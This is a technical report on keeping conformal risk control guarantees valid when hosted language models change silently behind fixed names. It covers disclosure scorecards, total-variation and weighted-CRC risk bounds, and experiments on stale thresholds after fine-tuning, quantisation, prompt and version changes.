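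Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures what companies disclose about such changes. It has 29 questions for nine companies that offer their own models through an API, and four more for seven hosts, most of which serve other companies' models. One rater answered them from public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access, using archived web pages when current ones weren't enough. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4.

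| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Documentation of a name that users can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias denotes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match an API response to the version evaluated | 0 |

The zero in the last row matters for CRC as well as for published safety tests, because a calibration set is also an evaluation of one version. The API may return the name of a snapshot, but the developer has no public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind today's answer are the ones that produced the calibration answers.

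Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, mostly for launches and prices. At most four describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show whether or how often a company has changed a model silently.

The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a model host, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and keeps old deployments available. A developer who recorded the hash during calibration can later confirm that the deployment is bit-for-bit identical.

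Hosts can also differ while using the same model name. Azure OpenAI applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. A threshold calibrated on one host therefore carries no guarantee on the other, even if both run identical weights.

Six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. These terms may discourage outsiders from publishing measurements that would warn a customer of a model change, though they probably aren't meant to stop the customer from counting its own tool's mistakes.

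### The same GPT-4.1 snapshot a year apart

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March 2023 responses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same models' responses that June. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). That result is now mainly of historical interest, but Facchini offers a more recent comparison under a single model name that includes a date.

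Facchini sent the same prompts to `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` on September 14, 2025 and on September 14, 2026. Each prompt contained a startup pitch and a founder profile, and the model decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name, gender and university varied across 216 combinations. Each combination was repeated 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run. The stored prompt files from the two dates are identical byte for byte.

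The model invested every time in both years, so a check of the decision alone would have missed the change in the amounts. Founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more than others in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. Founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with white American names in 2025, but this advantage disappeared in 2026. A joint test of nine such effects rejected the hypothesis that they had all stayed the same (p = 0.005). A further run in October 2026, five weeks after the September run, gave an elite-university advantage of 0.38, almost the same as before.

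This is suggestive but not conclusive. The joint test groups the answers by founder name, and with only 36 names, a test of many effects tends to reject the null hypothesis too often. When Facchini tested each effect separately with the same grouping and corrected for multiple testing, none was significant. The software for the first run also didn't store the model name that the API returned, so the only evidence that this snapshot produced the 2025 answers is the code that requested it. Even if the behaviour did change, Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced the model.

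Chauvin and colleagues tracked the token probabilities of hosted models and found no change on OpenAI's endpoints in the second half of 2025. Their monitoring overlapped with only the first three and a half months of Facchini's year, so the two results are compatible if GPT-4.1 changed in 2026. It is also possible that the model did not change and Facchini's two runs differed by chance.

Of the other models that Facchini ran in both September and October 2026, DeepSeek's and Mistral's showed no change that was significant after correction. For Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage of elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the API returned the same model name throughout. The timing of the October run was also odd, with the first fifth of the calls taking 48 minutes and the other four fifths taking 18. With only one repeat per model, Facchini leaves open whether Claude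 had changed or just varies this much. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, though this difference wasn't significant after correction. If such swings are real, a company that calibrates over one short period may sample only one state of the served model.

These effects are relevant to whether responses keep the same distribution, which CRC requires. But none of them is an error rate among responses above a confidence threshold, so they don't show how much a tool's risk would have risen.

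Chishti and colleagues also report that code Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for a database task passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. They take this as a sign that the infrastructure changed overnight. Ordinary variation would explain it just as well, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and used the chat website, where they couldn't control the randomness of the output.

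### Changes that the provider didn't intend

Anthropic's postmortem is firmer evidence that a served model can change while its name stays the same, because the provider itself confirmed the faults. Besides the routing error, Chishti and colleagues mention a bug that inserted non-ASCII characters, such as letters from other alphabets, into the output.

The two faults could affect the question-answering tool in opposite ways if it measures confidence by the agreement among repeated samples. Random stray characters would make the samples disagree, so the tool would abstain more often. The routing error was sticky, so all the samples for a question could have come from the same wrong server and agreed on a wrong answer, which the tool would then give.

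Better notice periods wouldn't have helped, because a provider can't announce a change it hasn't noticed. A threshold computed in July 2025 could have been out of date for almost four weeks by the time the routing error was at its worst. The same limit applies to any rule requiring providers to disclose updates, including the one Abraham and Bucknall propose for changes to filters, system prompts and routing.

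### What pinning a snapshot secures

Requesting a snapshot instead of an alias is still worthwhile because it avoids the most common documented change, in which the provider moves a name to a new model. If the provider keeps its word, the snapshot's weights also stay fixed and the developer can plan the switch to a new version. During the notice period, the developer can label the successor's answers and compute a new threshold while the old model is still running. The developer should also set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, because defaults differ between versions. For example, GPT-5 used medium effort by default, and GPT-5.1 used none.

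The provider can still change filters, routing and serving software under a pinned model name, and pinning doesn't protect against faults. The guarantee for a pinned model therefore depends on nothing else in the served model having changed, which the developer can't confirm from the name.

Snapshots are also temporary. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot in January 2027, 21 months after its date, and the main GPT-5 snapshot 16 months after its date. When OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` to a new version in January 2026, it told customers who wanted the old one to request `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. It shut that snapshot down in July, less than ten months after its date. So even a company that always pins a snapshot needs to plan for a new calibration set every year or two.

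A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines decides when the weights, filters and serving software change. It can recalibrate before each change, but it has to pay to run the model and can't use the closed models that lead the field.

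## Bounds on the rise in risk after an update

A developer who can't rule out a change behind a fixed name can still ask how much harm a change of a given size could do. The usual measure of size is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \left|P(A) - Q(A)\right|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is 0 if they are the same, and 1 if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. With finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's probabilities under P and Q, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q.

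### One switch after calibration

Let P be the distribution of a complete example (the question, its right answer and the served model's output) before the update, and Q the distribution afterwards. Suppose that the examples are independent, that all n calibration examples come from P, and that the next one comes from Q. As before, R_f(λ) and R_g(λ) are the expected losses of the old and new models at a fixed setting λ. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then at every λ

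$$R_g(\lambda) \le R_f(\lambda) + B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

For the question-answering tool, this follows directly from the definition of TV, because the expected loss is the probability of a single event, a wrong answer with confidence at least λ. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for graded losses. If a loss lies between A and B, its averages under P and Q differ by at most (B − A)·TV(P,Q).

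As before, the stale threshold λ̂ is independent of the next example, so the inequality holds at whatever value the calibration produced. Averaging over calibration sets gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^g_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_g(\hat\lambda)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[R_f(\hat\lambda)\right] + B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \alpha + B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The last step again uses the CRC theorem. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) states the same bound for frozen thresholds used to decide which arguments, such as an email's recipient, to allow in a language-model agent's tool calls. Since P and Q describe whole examples, the bound also covers a change in what users ask.

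A bound that depends only on TV can't be tighter than α + TV. Suppose the old risk is exactly α = 5%, and an update changes the answers to 3% of questions from correct to confidently wrong without changing anything else. Then TV is 0.03 and the new risk is 8%, which is exactly α + TV.

The bound is easiest to apply when only the routing changes. If a provider diverts a share s of requests to another variant, the distance is at most s, however badly that variant behaves. In Anthropic's routing fault, the share of misrouted requests rose from about 0.8% to 16%, so the distance was at most 0.152. Ignoring the fact that routing was sticky, a tool calibrated to 5% in early August would have had a risk of at most 20.2% at the peak. This calculation uses only the shares, which Anthropic published after the event.

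Like the theorem behind it, the bound holds on average over calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a version for the calibration set drawn, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ and adds a term of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 999 examples and δ = 0.1, that term is 3.9 percentage points. The tool can get a tighter bound from the Beta distribution in the first section, under which 90% of calibration sets lead to a risk before the update below about 5.9%. Adding 5.9% to the distance gives the same kind of guarantee with an extra term of 0.9 points instead of 3.9.

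### Why the original paper's bound is so much larger

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound for arbitrary shifts. If calibration example i has distribution P_i and the next example has distribution Q, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + B\left(\mathrm{TV}(P_1,Q)+\dots+\mathrm{TV}(P_n,Q)\right).$$

If the update moves the distribution by 0.05, the company with 999 calibration examples gets a bound of 0.05 + 999 × 0.05 = 50 on its loss. This is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Labelling more questions before the update makes the bound even looser.

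The bounds differ because the two proofs replace different examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues restore exchangeability by replacing every calibration example with a fresh draw from the new distribution. They apply the CRC theorem to this hypothetical sequence, then add a term to the bound for each of the n replacements. The argument for one switch keeps the calibration set and replaces only the next example, so it adds only one term.

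Adding up n distances is crude, but even with the exact distance between the two whole calibration sets, the bound would still be about 94%. When two versions are 0.05 apart, a single answer is poor evidence of which one produced it, but 999 answers together are strong evidence, so the distance between the two sets of 999 is almost 0.9 or more.

The larger bound is more general because it allows each calibration example to have a different distribution. This would matter if the provider changed the model several times during calibration, though we describe less demanding ways to handle that case below.

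### Which distribution to compare

A developer has some freedom to choose what P and Q describe, and that choice can matter more than the update. Suppose an update makes the tool's model more confident but no more accurate. The model still gets 150 of the 999 questions wrong, but at the stale threshold of 0.80 the tool now answers 749 questions instead of 599.

| At λ = 0.80 | Before | After | Change |
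|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers, model right | 550 | 651 | +101 |
| Tool answers, model wrong | 49 | 98 | +49 |
| Tool abstains, model right | 299 | 198 | −101 |
| Tool abstains, model wrong | 101 | 52 | −49 |

If we take these counts as the true probabilities, the risk has doubled from 4.9% to 9.8%, and the share of wrong answers among those given has risen from 8.2% to 13.1%. Half the sum of the absolute changes is 150, so the distance over the four outcomes is 150/999, or 0.15, and the bound is 0.20. The bound is about twice the actual risk because, for 101 of the 150 questions that changed outcome, the tool used to withhold a right answer and now gives it, which does not raise the risk.

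Comparing only the loss at this threshold gives a tighter bound. The tool produced a loss on 49 questions before the update and on 98 afterwards, so the distance is 0.049 and the bound is 0.099, just above the actual risk of 0.098.

Measuring the distance between full response texts can make the bound too loose to be useful. If the update makes the model open every reply with "Certainly", which it never did before, the distance between the old and new texts is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. But the risk hasn't changed if the company's parser still extracts the same answers with the same confidences.

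Applying a fixed function to the examples, such as summarising them, cannot increase the distance. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make this point for conformal prediction, where the guarantee depends only on the scores. They give a time-series example in which the distance between raw data sequences stays well above zero while the distance between the prediction errors goes to zero as the sample grows. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses only the distributions of scores for the same reason.

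However, the summary must still determine the loss. The model in the table gets 150 questions wrong both before and after the update, so the distance between the two distributions of right and wrong is 0. With that distance, the formula would give a bound of 5%, which is false because the tool's loss also depends on confidence.

### The largest rise over all thresholds

The figure of 0.099 compares the models at 0.80, the threshold that one particular calibration set produced. Another set might have produced 0.78 or 0.83. A bound on the average over calibration sets has to allow for this, and the simplest way is to take the worst case:

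$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^g_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\right] \le \alpha + \sup_\lambda\left\{R_g(\lambda) - R_f(\lambda)\right\}.$$

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) derives this bound for a language model that answers mathematics problems within a fixed length and withholds answers when its token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty. Its loss is the same as the tool's. Suppose the gap between the two models in the table is widest at λ = 0.85, where the old model produces 30 wrong answers and the new one 90. Then the largest rise in risk is 60/999, or about 6 percentage points, and the bound is 11%.

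This bound is never larger than the one from TV, and unlike TV it depends on the direction of the change. An update that turns 3% of questions from confident wrong answers into right ones has the same TV as the update in the earlier example, which did the reverse. But with this update R_g is never above R_f, so the largest rise is 0 (both models have zero risk when the tool always abstains) and the bound stays at α. The section on exchangeability gives the same condition, R_g never above R_f, for a stale threshold to remain safe.

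For prediction sets, the corresponding quantity is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the scores. This distance closely tracked changes in coverage in the fine-tuning experiments of Shihab and colleagues. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) proves that coverage falls by at most this distance if the calibration scores all have the same distribution.

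*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the Kolmogorov distance with a bound based on the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This bound can be much looser than the Kolmogorov distance. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an update adds 0.05 to all of them, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.05, but the Wasserstein bound is √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32.

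All of these bounds add something to α, which makes them weak when α is small. With a target of 0.1% and a distance of 1%, the bound is eleven times the target. Barber and colleagues raise this problem and prove a multiplicative bound under stronger assumptions. For a single switch there is an easy version: if the update makes no loss-producing outcome more than c times as likely, the new risk is at most c·α. In the table, wrong answers above the threshold became twice as common, so for a comparison at that threshold c = 2 and the bound is 10%, half of what TV gave for the same four outcomes. (Such ratios are also what a developer needs to reweight old calibration data.)

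### Weights fixed in advance

The discussion so far has assumed that every calibration example came from the old model. A company that keeps labelling answers will eventually have examples from before and after an update, without knowing when the update happened. Farinhas and colleagues modify CRC for such cases by giving some examples, usually the recent ones, more weight.

The developer gives each example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. Write N_w for the sum of the weights. The rule is to take the smallest λ with

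$$\frac{w_1L_1(\lambda)+\dots+w_nL_n(\lambda)+B}{N_w+1}\le\alpha,$$

which is the ordinary CRC rule if all weights are 1. For losses between A and B, Farinhas and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\right]\le\alpha+(B-A)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{N_w+1}\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^i).$$

Here Z is the whole sequence of examples, ending with the next one, and Z^i is the same sequence with example i and the next one swapped. If the examples are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so every TV(Z, Z^i) is 0 and the original guarantee holds. If the examples are independent and the distribution of example i is at a distance t from that of the next one, Barber and colleagues show that TV(Z, Z^i) is at most 2t − t². It can be close to 2t because the swap changes the distribution at two places in the sequence.

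In their proof, Farinhas and colleagues swap the next example with one chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Their bound therefore includes the effect of a single swap, averaged over the weights, whereas the bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues includes the effects of n replacements. Farinhas and colleagues describe that earlier bound as a special case of theirs with all weights equal to 1. For independent examples, the earlier bound does follow from theirs, but it is weaker by a factor of about n/2. With 999 examples at a distance of 0.05, their bound is 14.7%, compared with 5,000% for the earlier one. The direct argument for one switch gives a tighter bound of 10%, but theirs also applies when the switch falls in the middle of calibration. In the earlier example with 500 outputs from f and 499 from g, a distance of 0.06 between the models gives a bound of 10.8%,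 against an actual risk of 7.8%.

### A change 200 examples ago

Suppose the company has 999 labelled examples and the newest 200 came after an update. It weights each example by 0.99 to the power of its age, as in the experiments of Farinhas and colleagues, where the newest example has age 1. The weights add up to 99, or 100 with the next example included. The 799 old examples account for about 13% of that total, compared with 80% without weights.

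Even if the old and new models had nothing in common, so that every distance to an old example was 1, the risk would be at most 5% + 13.3%, or 18.3%. Barber and colleagues give a general formula for this worst case. With weights of ρ to the power of age, the excess is at most ρ^k once there are k labelled examples since the last change. If the two models are only 0.05 apart, the bound falls to 6.3%, compared with 12.8% for equal weights.

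For the updated model in the table, at λ = 0.80, the old examples produce a loss 4.9% of the time and the new ones 9.8%. The left side of the rule is then typically about 6.0% with equal weights and 10.1% with the decaying ones. Both exceed the 5% target, so both versions of the rule raise the threshold. But with the equal weights of ordinary CRC, the left side exceeds the target by only about one percentage point, while the updated model's risk exceeds it by almost five.

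The price is a smaller effective sample. The total weight is about 100, so the B term contributes 1% instead of 0.1%, however many examples the company labels. In general, this term is at least (1 − ρ)·B. With B = 1 and a target of 5%, any ρ of 0.95 or below therefore forces the tool to abstain on everything. (Random variation in the weighted average grows less than the B term suggests. By a measure that Barber and colleagues use, the effective sample size is about 199.)

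If the company knew the date of the update, it could run ordinary CRC on the 200 new examples alone, allowing nine wrong answers. This would guarantee a risk of at most 5%, with no extra term. Farinhas and colleagues justify exponential decay for gradual drift, in which the distance grows by at most a fixed amount with each step into the past. A silent update is more like a jump, and decaying weights are a compromise when its date is unknown.

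This theorem also doesn't cover weights that the company chooses by guessing from the outputs when the change happened. For weights that depend on the data, the bound uses distances conditional on the weights, which are even harder to know.

Immediately after an update, k is 0 and the worst-case excess is 100%, so the weights give no protection. Reducing the worst-case excess to one percentage point takes 458 labelled examples from the new model. A company that labels 999 answers once and then stops gets none of this reduction.

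Farinhas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stream of 2,000 examples in which the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly after 500 examples and again after 1,500. The loss was the share of true labels the system missed, and the target was 20%. Over ten runs, ordinary CRC missed 24.6% on average and the weighted version missed 19.6%. The weighted version also returned to the target sooner after each change. On a stream without changes, ordinary CRC missed 19.1% and the weighted version 18.1%, so the weights made the system a little more cautious than it needed to be.

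A similar simulation by Barber and colleagues, with prediction intervals and a coverage target of 90%, gave less favourable results. The weighted method reached 88.4% and the ordinary one 83.5%, so the weights recovered most of the lost coverage. In both simulations, a correct label arrived after every example and the researchers kept refitting the prediction model on the new data. A developer who uses a model through an API can't refit it and usually has to pay for each label, so these results are probably optimistic for a hosted model.

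### Where the distance would come from

Except for the worst case for decaying weights, these bounds give a useful number only once someone supplies a distance between the models. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the true distance is typically unknown, and Rahman and colleagues call the bound for one switch useful only if TV is known or tightly bounded. The worst case for decaying weights assumes nothing about how far apart the models are, but it needs the number of labelled examples since the last change, which a silent update also conceals.

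A developer can assume a maximum distance that an update will move the distribution and calibrate to a stricter target. To keep the risk within 5% after any single update that moves the distribution by at most 0.02, the company would set α to 3%, and the rule would allow 29 wrong answers among the 999 instead of 49. At an assumed distance of 0.049, the rule would allow no wrong answers, and at 0.05 the tool would have to abstain on everything. A 5% target therefore could not cover the updated model in the table, whose largest rise is 0.06. The assumed distance is a guess about the provider's future behaviour, and none of the documented promises about versions limits how far a model's error rate may move.

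After an update, the company could estimate the rise in risk from labelled answers by the new model, but it could also use those labels to recalibrate. Unlabelled outputs cost less, but they can only show that the distance is large, because the distance between the old and new distributions of confidence is a lower limit on the distance between complete examples. The bounds need an upper limit. If an update left every confidence unchanged but made more of the confident answers wrong, the two distributions of confidence would be identical. Without labels or an assumption about how confidence relates to correctness, the company would know only that the risk can't exceed the share of questions the tool answers, which is 60% before the update in the table and 75% after it.

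## Experiments on stale thresholds after a model change

No published study appears to have run conformal risk control (CRC) across an unannounced update of a hosted model, or even across two announced versions. Announced versions would be easy to compare, because both usually stay available for a while. For a silent update, researchers would need labelled outputs from before a change they didn't know was coming. The evidence comes from experiments that keep a conformal threshold fixed while changing the model in some other way, and from comparisons of real versions that don't use a conformal threshold.

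The most detailed experiment is the fine-tuning study by Shihab and colleagues. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the weights fixed and changed how the model runs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* includes a test with new prompts. Two studies examined changes between real versions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tracked how well models met a list of requirements, and Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared the scores that successive models gave to the same documents.

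| Experiment | What changes | What it measures | How it differs from a silent API update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | Weights, through fine-tuning | Coverage | Small open models, narrow training, and a changing mix of tasks |
| Doula and Mühlhäuser | Quantisation and temperature | Coverage | Small open models, with settings the researchers chose |
| *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* | Prompt template | Errors among questions answered | One small open model and a visible change |
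| Yang and colleagues | Versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 | How often outputs meet a requirement | Named versions, no threshold |
| Zhang and Yang | Versions of GPT-5 and other models | Scores given as a judge | Named versions, no conformal threshold |

In CRC's terms, a coverage target of 90% is α = 10%, and a coverage of 61% is a risk of 39%.

### Coverage after fine-tuning

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, from Pythia with 410 million parameters to Llama-3 with 8 billion, on eight sequences of tasks. Two sequences rotate through GLUE and SuperGLUE, collections of short language-understanding tests. Three start with general questions and move to law, medicine or programming. One uses exam questions of increasing difficulty, one uses news topics, and the last mixes several of these. At each step, they trained the model on 10,000 examples of one task with LoRA, a fine-tuning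 method that saves compute by learning a small correction to the original weights. They then measured coverage with the old thresholds, which they had set for 90% coverage.

The contrast was greatest for Llama-3 8B, whose coverage fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Over the seven sequences in which models choose among fixed answers, the paper reports that coverage fell about 3.4 times as much as accuracy, though the average losses in its results table (20.6 and 5.4 points) give a ratio closer to 3.8. The two largest models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, lost the most coverage and the least accuracy. If the larger models that providers sell followed the same pattern, stale thresholds would be a bigger problem for them, but results from five small models can't establish this.

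The table shows the coverage, in percent, that the old thresholds achieved in one run with Pythia-1.4B after each round of training on a GLUE task. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. RTE is a similar task with two possible answers.

| Test questions | Before | After SST-2 | After MRPC | After CoLA | After MNLI | After QNLI | After RTE |
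|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87 | 34 | 70 | 67 | 97 | 80 | 100 |
| RTE | 93 | 70 | 93 | 51 | 83 | 92 | 92 |
| Average of all six tasks | 90 | 67 | 87 | 66 | 88 | 90 | 93 |

The first round of training used SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled as positive or negative and unrelated to MNLI. MNLI coverage fell by 53 points, while MNLI accuracy changed by only two points. Accuracy had little room to fall because the model had initially answered only 30% of the MNLI questions correctly, about what guessing among three answers would give.

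Coverage also recovered without recalibration. After the last round it averaged 93%, above the target, and the MNLI sets always contained the right answer. This is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 15 points that the paper reports over three runs of the same model and sequence, especially since the standard deviations it reports are typically one to three points. The end-of-sequence losses therefore deserve some caution. The run still shows that a threshold can be far too lax after one model change and too strict after another.

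Training on film reviews alone is also more likely to disturb other abilities than a provider's update, which usually aims at broad improvement. The mix of tasks behind the averages changes along each sequence. However, the GLUE run measures each task on its own questions, so the change in coverage there comes from the model.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, but a conformal threshold also depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer, whatever its rank.

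Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 13%. Before an update, the model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, so all three qualify. Afterwards it gives them 85%, 10% and 5%, and only the first does. If the second answer is correct, the set no longer contains it, even though the model's top answer, and therefore its accuracy, hasn't changed. The same sharpening would hurt the question-answering tool from earlier sections, because a wrong answer whose confidence was 0.50 now has 0.85 and passes the threshold of 0.80.

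Shihab and colleagues think this is what happened, and that larger models suffer more because their probabilities are more sharply concentrated to start with. Their main evidence is the comparison mentioned in the section on exchangeability, in which the largest gap between the old and new score distributions explained 89% of the variance in coverage changes and accuracy explained 18%. The first figure is partly built in. The change in coverage is itself the gap between the two distributions at the threshold, so it can't exceed the largest gap anywhere. The low figure for accuracy is the more informative of the two. (Computing the gap also takes labels, since each score belongs to the right answer.)

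Protecting accuracy during fine-tuning did much less to protect coverage. The paper tested ten standard methods for preserving old skills, using Llama-3 8B and the mixed sequence. The method that best preserved accuracy stores 5% of the earlier training examples and mixes them into later training. It cut the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.7, but the loss of coverage only from 33.1 points to 22.8. A provider that tested a new version for lost accuracy could easily approve a model like this one, and a developer who reran an accuracy benchmark would see little reason to recalibrate.

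### Changing how the same model runs

Doula and Mühlhäuser isolate the effect better because they keep the weights and questions fixed. They ran eight open models of up to about 7 billion parameters in twelve configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely next word even more likely, without changing the order of the candidates. The researchers calibrated in one configuration and tested in another, with a coverage target of 90%.

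The deployed models used 4-bit weights and a low temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, calibrating in the same configuration gave an average coverage of 90.2%. Calibrating in the other eleven configurations gave 63.9% on average, and 50.8% in the worst configuration for each model. The prediction sets also got smaller. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average set shrank from 7.2 options to 4.2, which could look like an improvement if nobody checked how often the sets still contained the right answer.

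These averages are weak evidence about the effect of quantisation alone, because nine of the eleven mismatched configurations also had a different temperature, which a developer can often set in the request. The averages are better evidence for the mechanism above than for the harm a provider would do by switching to 4-bit weights without notice.

The effects were milder on other benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, average coverage fell from 91% to 83%. On MobileActions, which tests whether a model picks the right phone function, coverage stayed within a few points of the target. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14, a topic-classification task, the mismatch raised coverage from 91% to 95%. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that predicted how bad a given mismatch would be.

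The researchers also calibrated a threshold in every configuration and used the most cautious of the twelve. This met the target in nearly all cases but produced larger sets. Developers can do the same only for configurations they can run and label, so they can't include a change they don't know about.

### A new prompt

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tests changes to the prompt template, which gives some idea of what a changed system prompt could do, though the researchers made these changes themselves. They calibrated Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then either rephrased the prompt in formal academic language or asked the model to reason in explicit steps.

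The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the questions answered. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives errors as a share of all questions, which is the quantity the original CRC controls.

| Prompt | Threshold | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Errors among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Original | 86.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Formal | Stale | 90.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
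| Reasoning | Stale | 67.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning | Recalibrated | 36.0% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

The formal prompt did almost no harm, and recalibrating for it changed nothing. The reasoning prompt raised the error rate to twice the target. Recalibration lowered it to 6.7%, but the system then answered just over a third of the questions.

According to the paper, reasoning spreads the model's probability over more possibilities, so its uncertainty scores rise even on questions it gets right. This explains the extra abstentions but not the extra errors. If every score had risen, a fixed threshold would have let through fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. Instead, the number of wrong answers more than doubled, so the model must have made more mistakes, become more confident in the ones it made, or both.

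The system's abstention rate rose from 13% to 33% of questions, while its risk went well over the limit. A developer watching only the abstention rate would have mistaken the increase for added caution.

The same paper also tested quantised models, but recalibrated at each level of precision, so those results don't show what a stale threshold would do. They do show that usable confidence can fall much more than accuracy. When Gemma-3-4B went from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, its accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.1%, while the share of questions it could answer within the target fell from 29% to 6%.

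### How much a fresh threshold recovers

Shihab and colleagues compared several ways of replacing the stale threshold, again on Llama-3 8B and the mixed sequence.

| Threshold used after fine-tuning | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Stale threshold | 33.1 |
| One new threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Probabilities rescaled separately for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
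| New threshold for each task, 200 examples each | 1.8 |
| New threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 |

Recalibrating for each task works because the calibration examples and the test questions again go through the same model. The researchers kept 200 labelled questions per task out of training and reran them after each update, so they needed new scores from the model but no new labels. This takes less work than it would for a tool that gives free-form answers, where someone has to mark each new answer.

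The loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task and 0.6 with 1,000. The remaining loss is probably ordinary variation between calibration sets. With 200 examples, true coverage is typically within about two points of 90%.

The pooled threshold did worse because its guarantee covers only the mixture of tasks. The threshold from the latest task did worse still. A company that recalibrates on its users' most recent questions could make the same mistake if those questions vary from week to week.

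### Changes between real versions

Yang and colleagues compared three GPT-4o snapshots from May, August and November 2024, and three successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task and left out the rest, and scripts or a language model checked how often the outputs met each one.

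Most results stayed within one percentage point or improved, but in 22.9% of cases across both model families, the newer version met a requirement less often. The August snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May snapshot to write skimmable answers, and 14% less likely to mention customer support, when prompts didn't ask for either. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that prompts left out, nearly twice the share for those they stated.

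This is mildly encouraging for users of CRC, since most updates preserved or improved most behaviour. But a threshold relies on a confidence of 0.80 meaning the same thing after an update as it did during calibration, and prompts rarely mention this requirement. Unstated requirements regressed more often, which suggests that this is the kind of behaviour an update might disturb.

Zhang and Yang come closer to testing a fixed cut-off on hosted models. They had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score the same research proposals with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and disagreement between the two at the decision boundary was 33%. Using 48 test proposals to map the old scores onto the new scale cut this to 19%. Disagreement on those 48 proposals had been only 12.5%, so the small, specially chosen test set understated the problem. These figures measure agreement between the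 two versions, so they don't show how often either one was wrong.

In the same study, one new version was more lenient. The open model Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5, and it was also much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. A company that kept its old pass mark after this upgrade might let through more flawed proposals, even though its judge had improved.

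Mistral-Small 3.2 failed differently, by giving 93% of proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them would have noticed nothing wrong. CRC could still guarantee the target risk level after recalibration on scores like these, but almost all proposals would have to pass or fail together.

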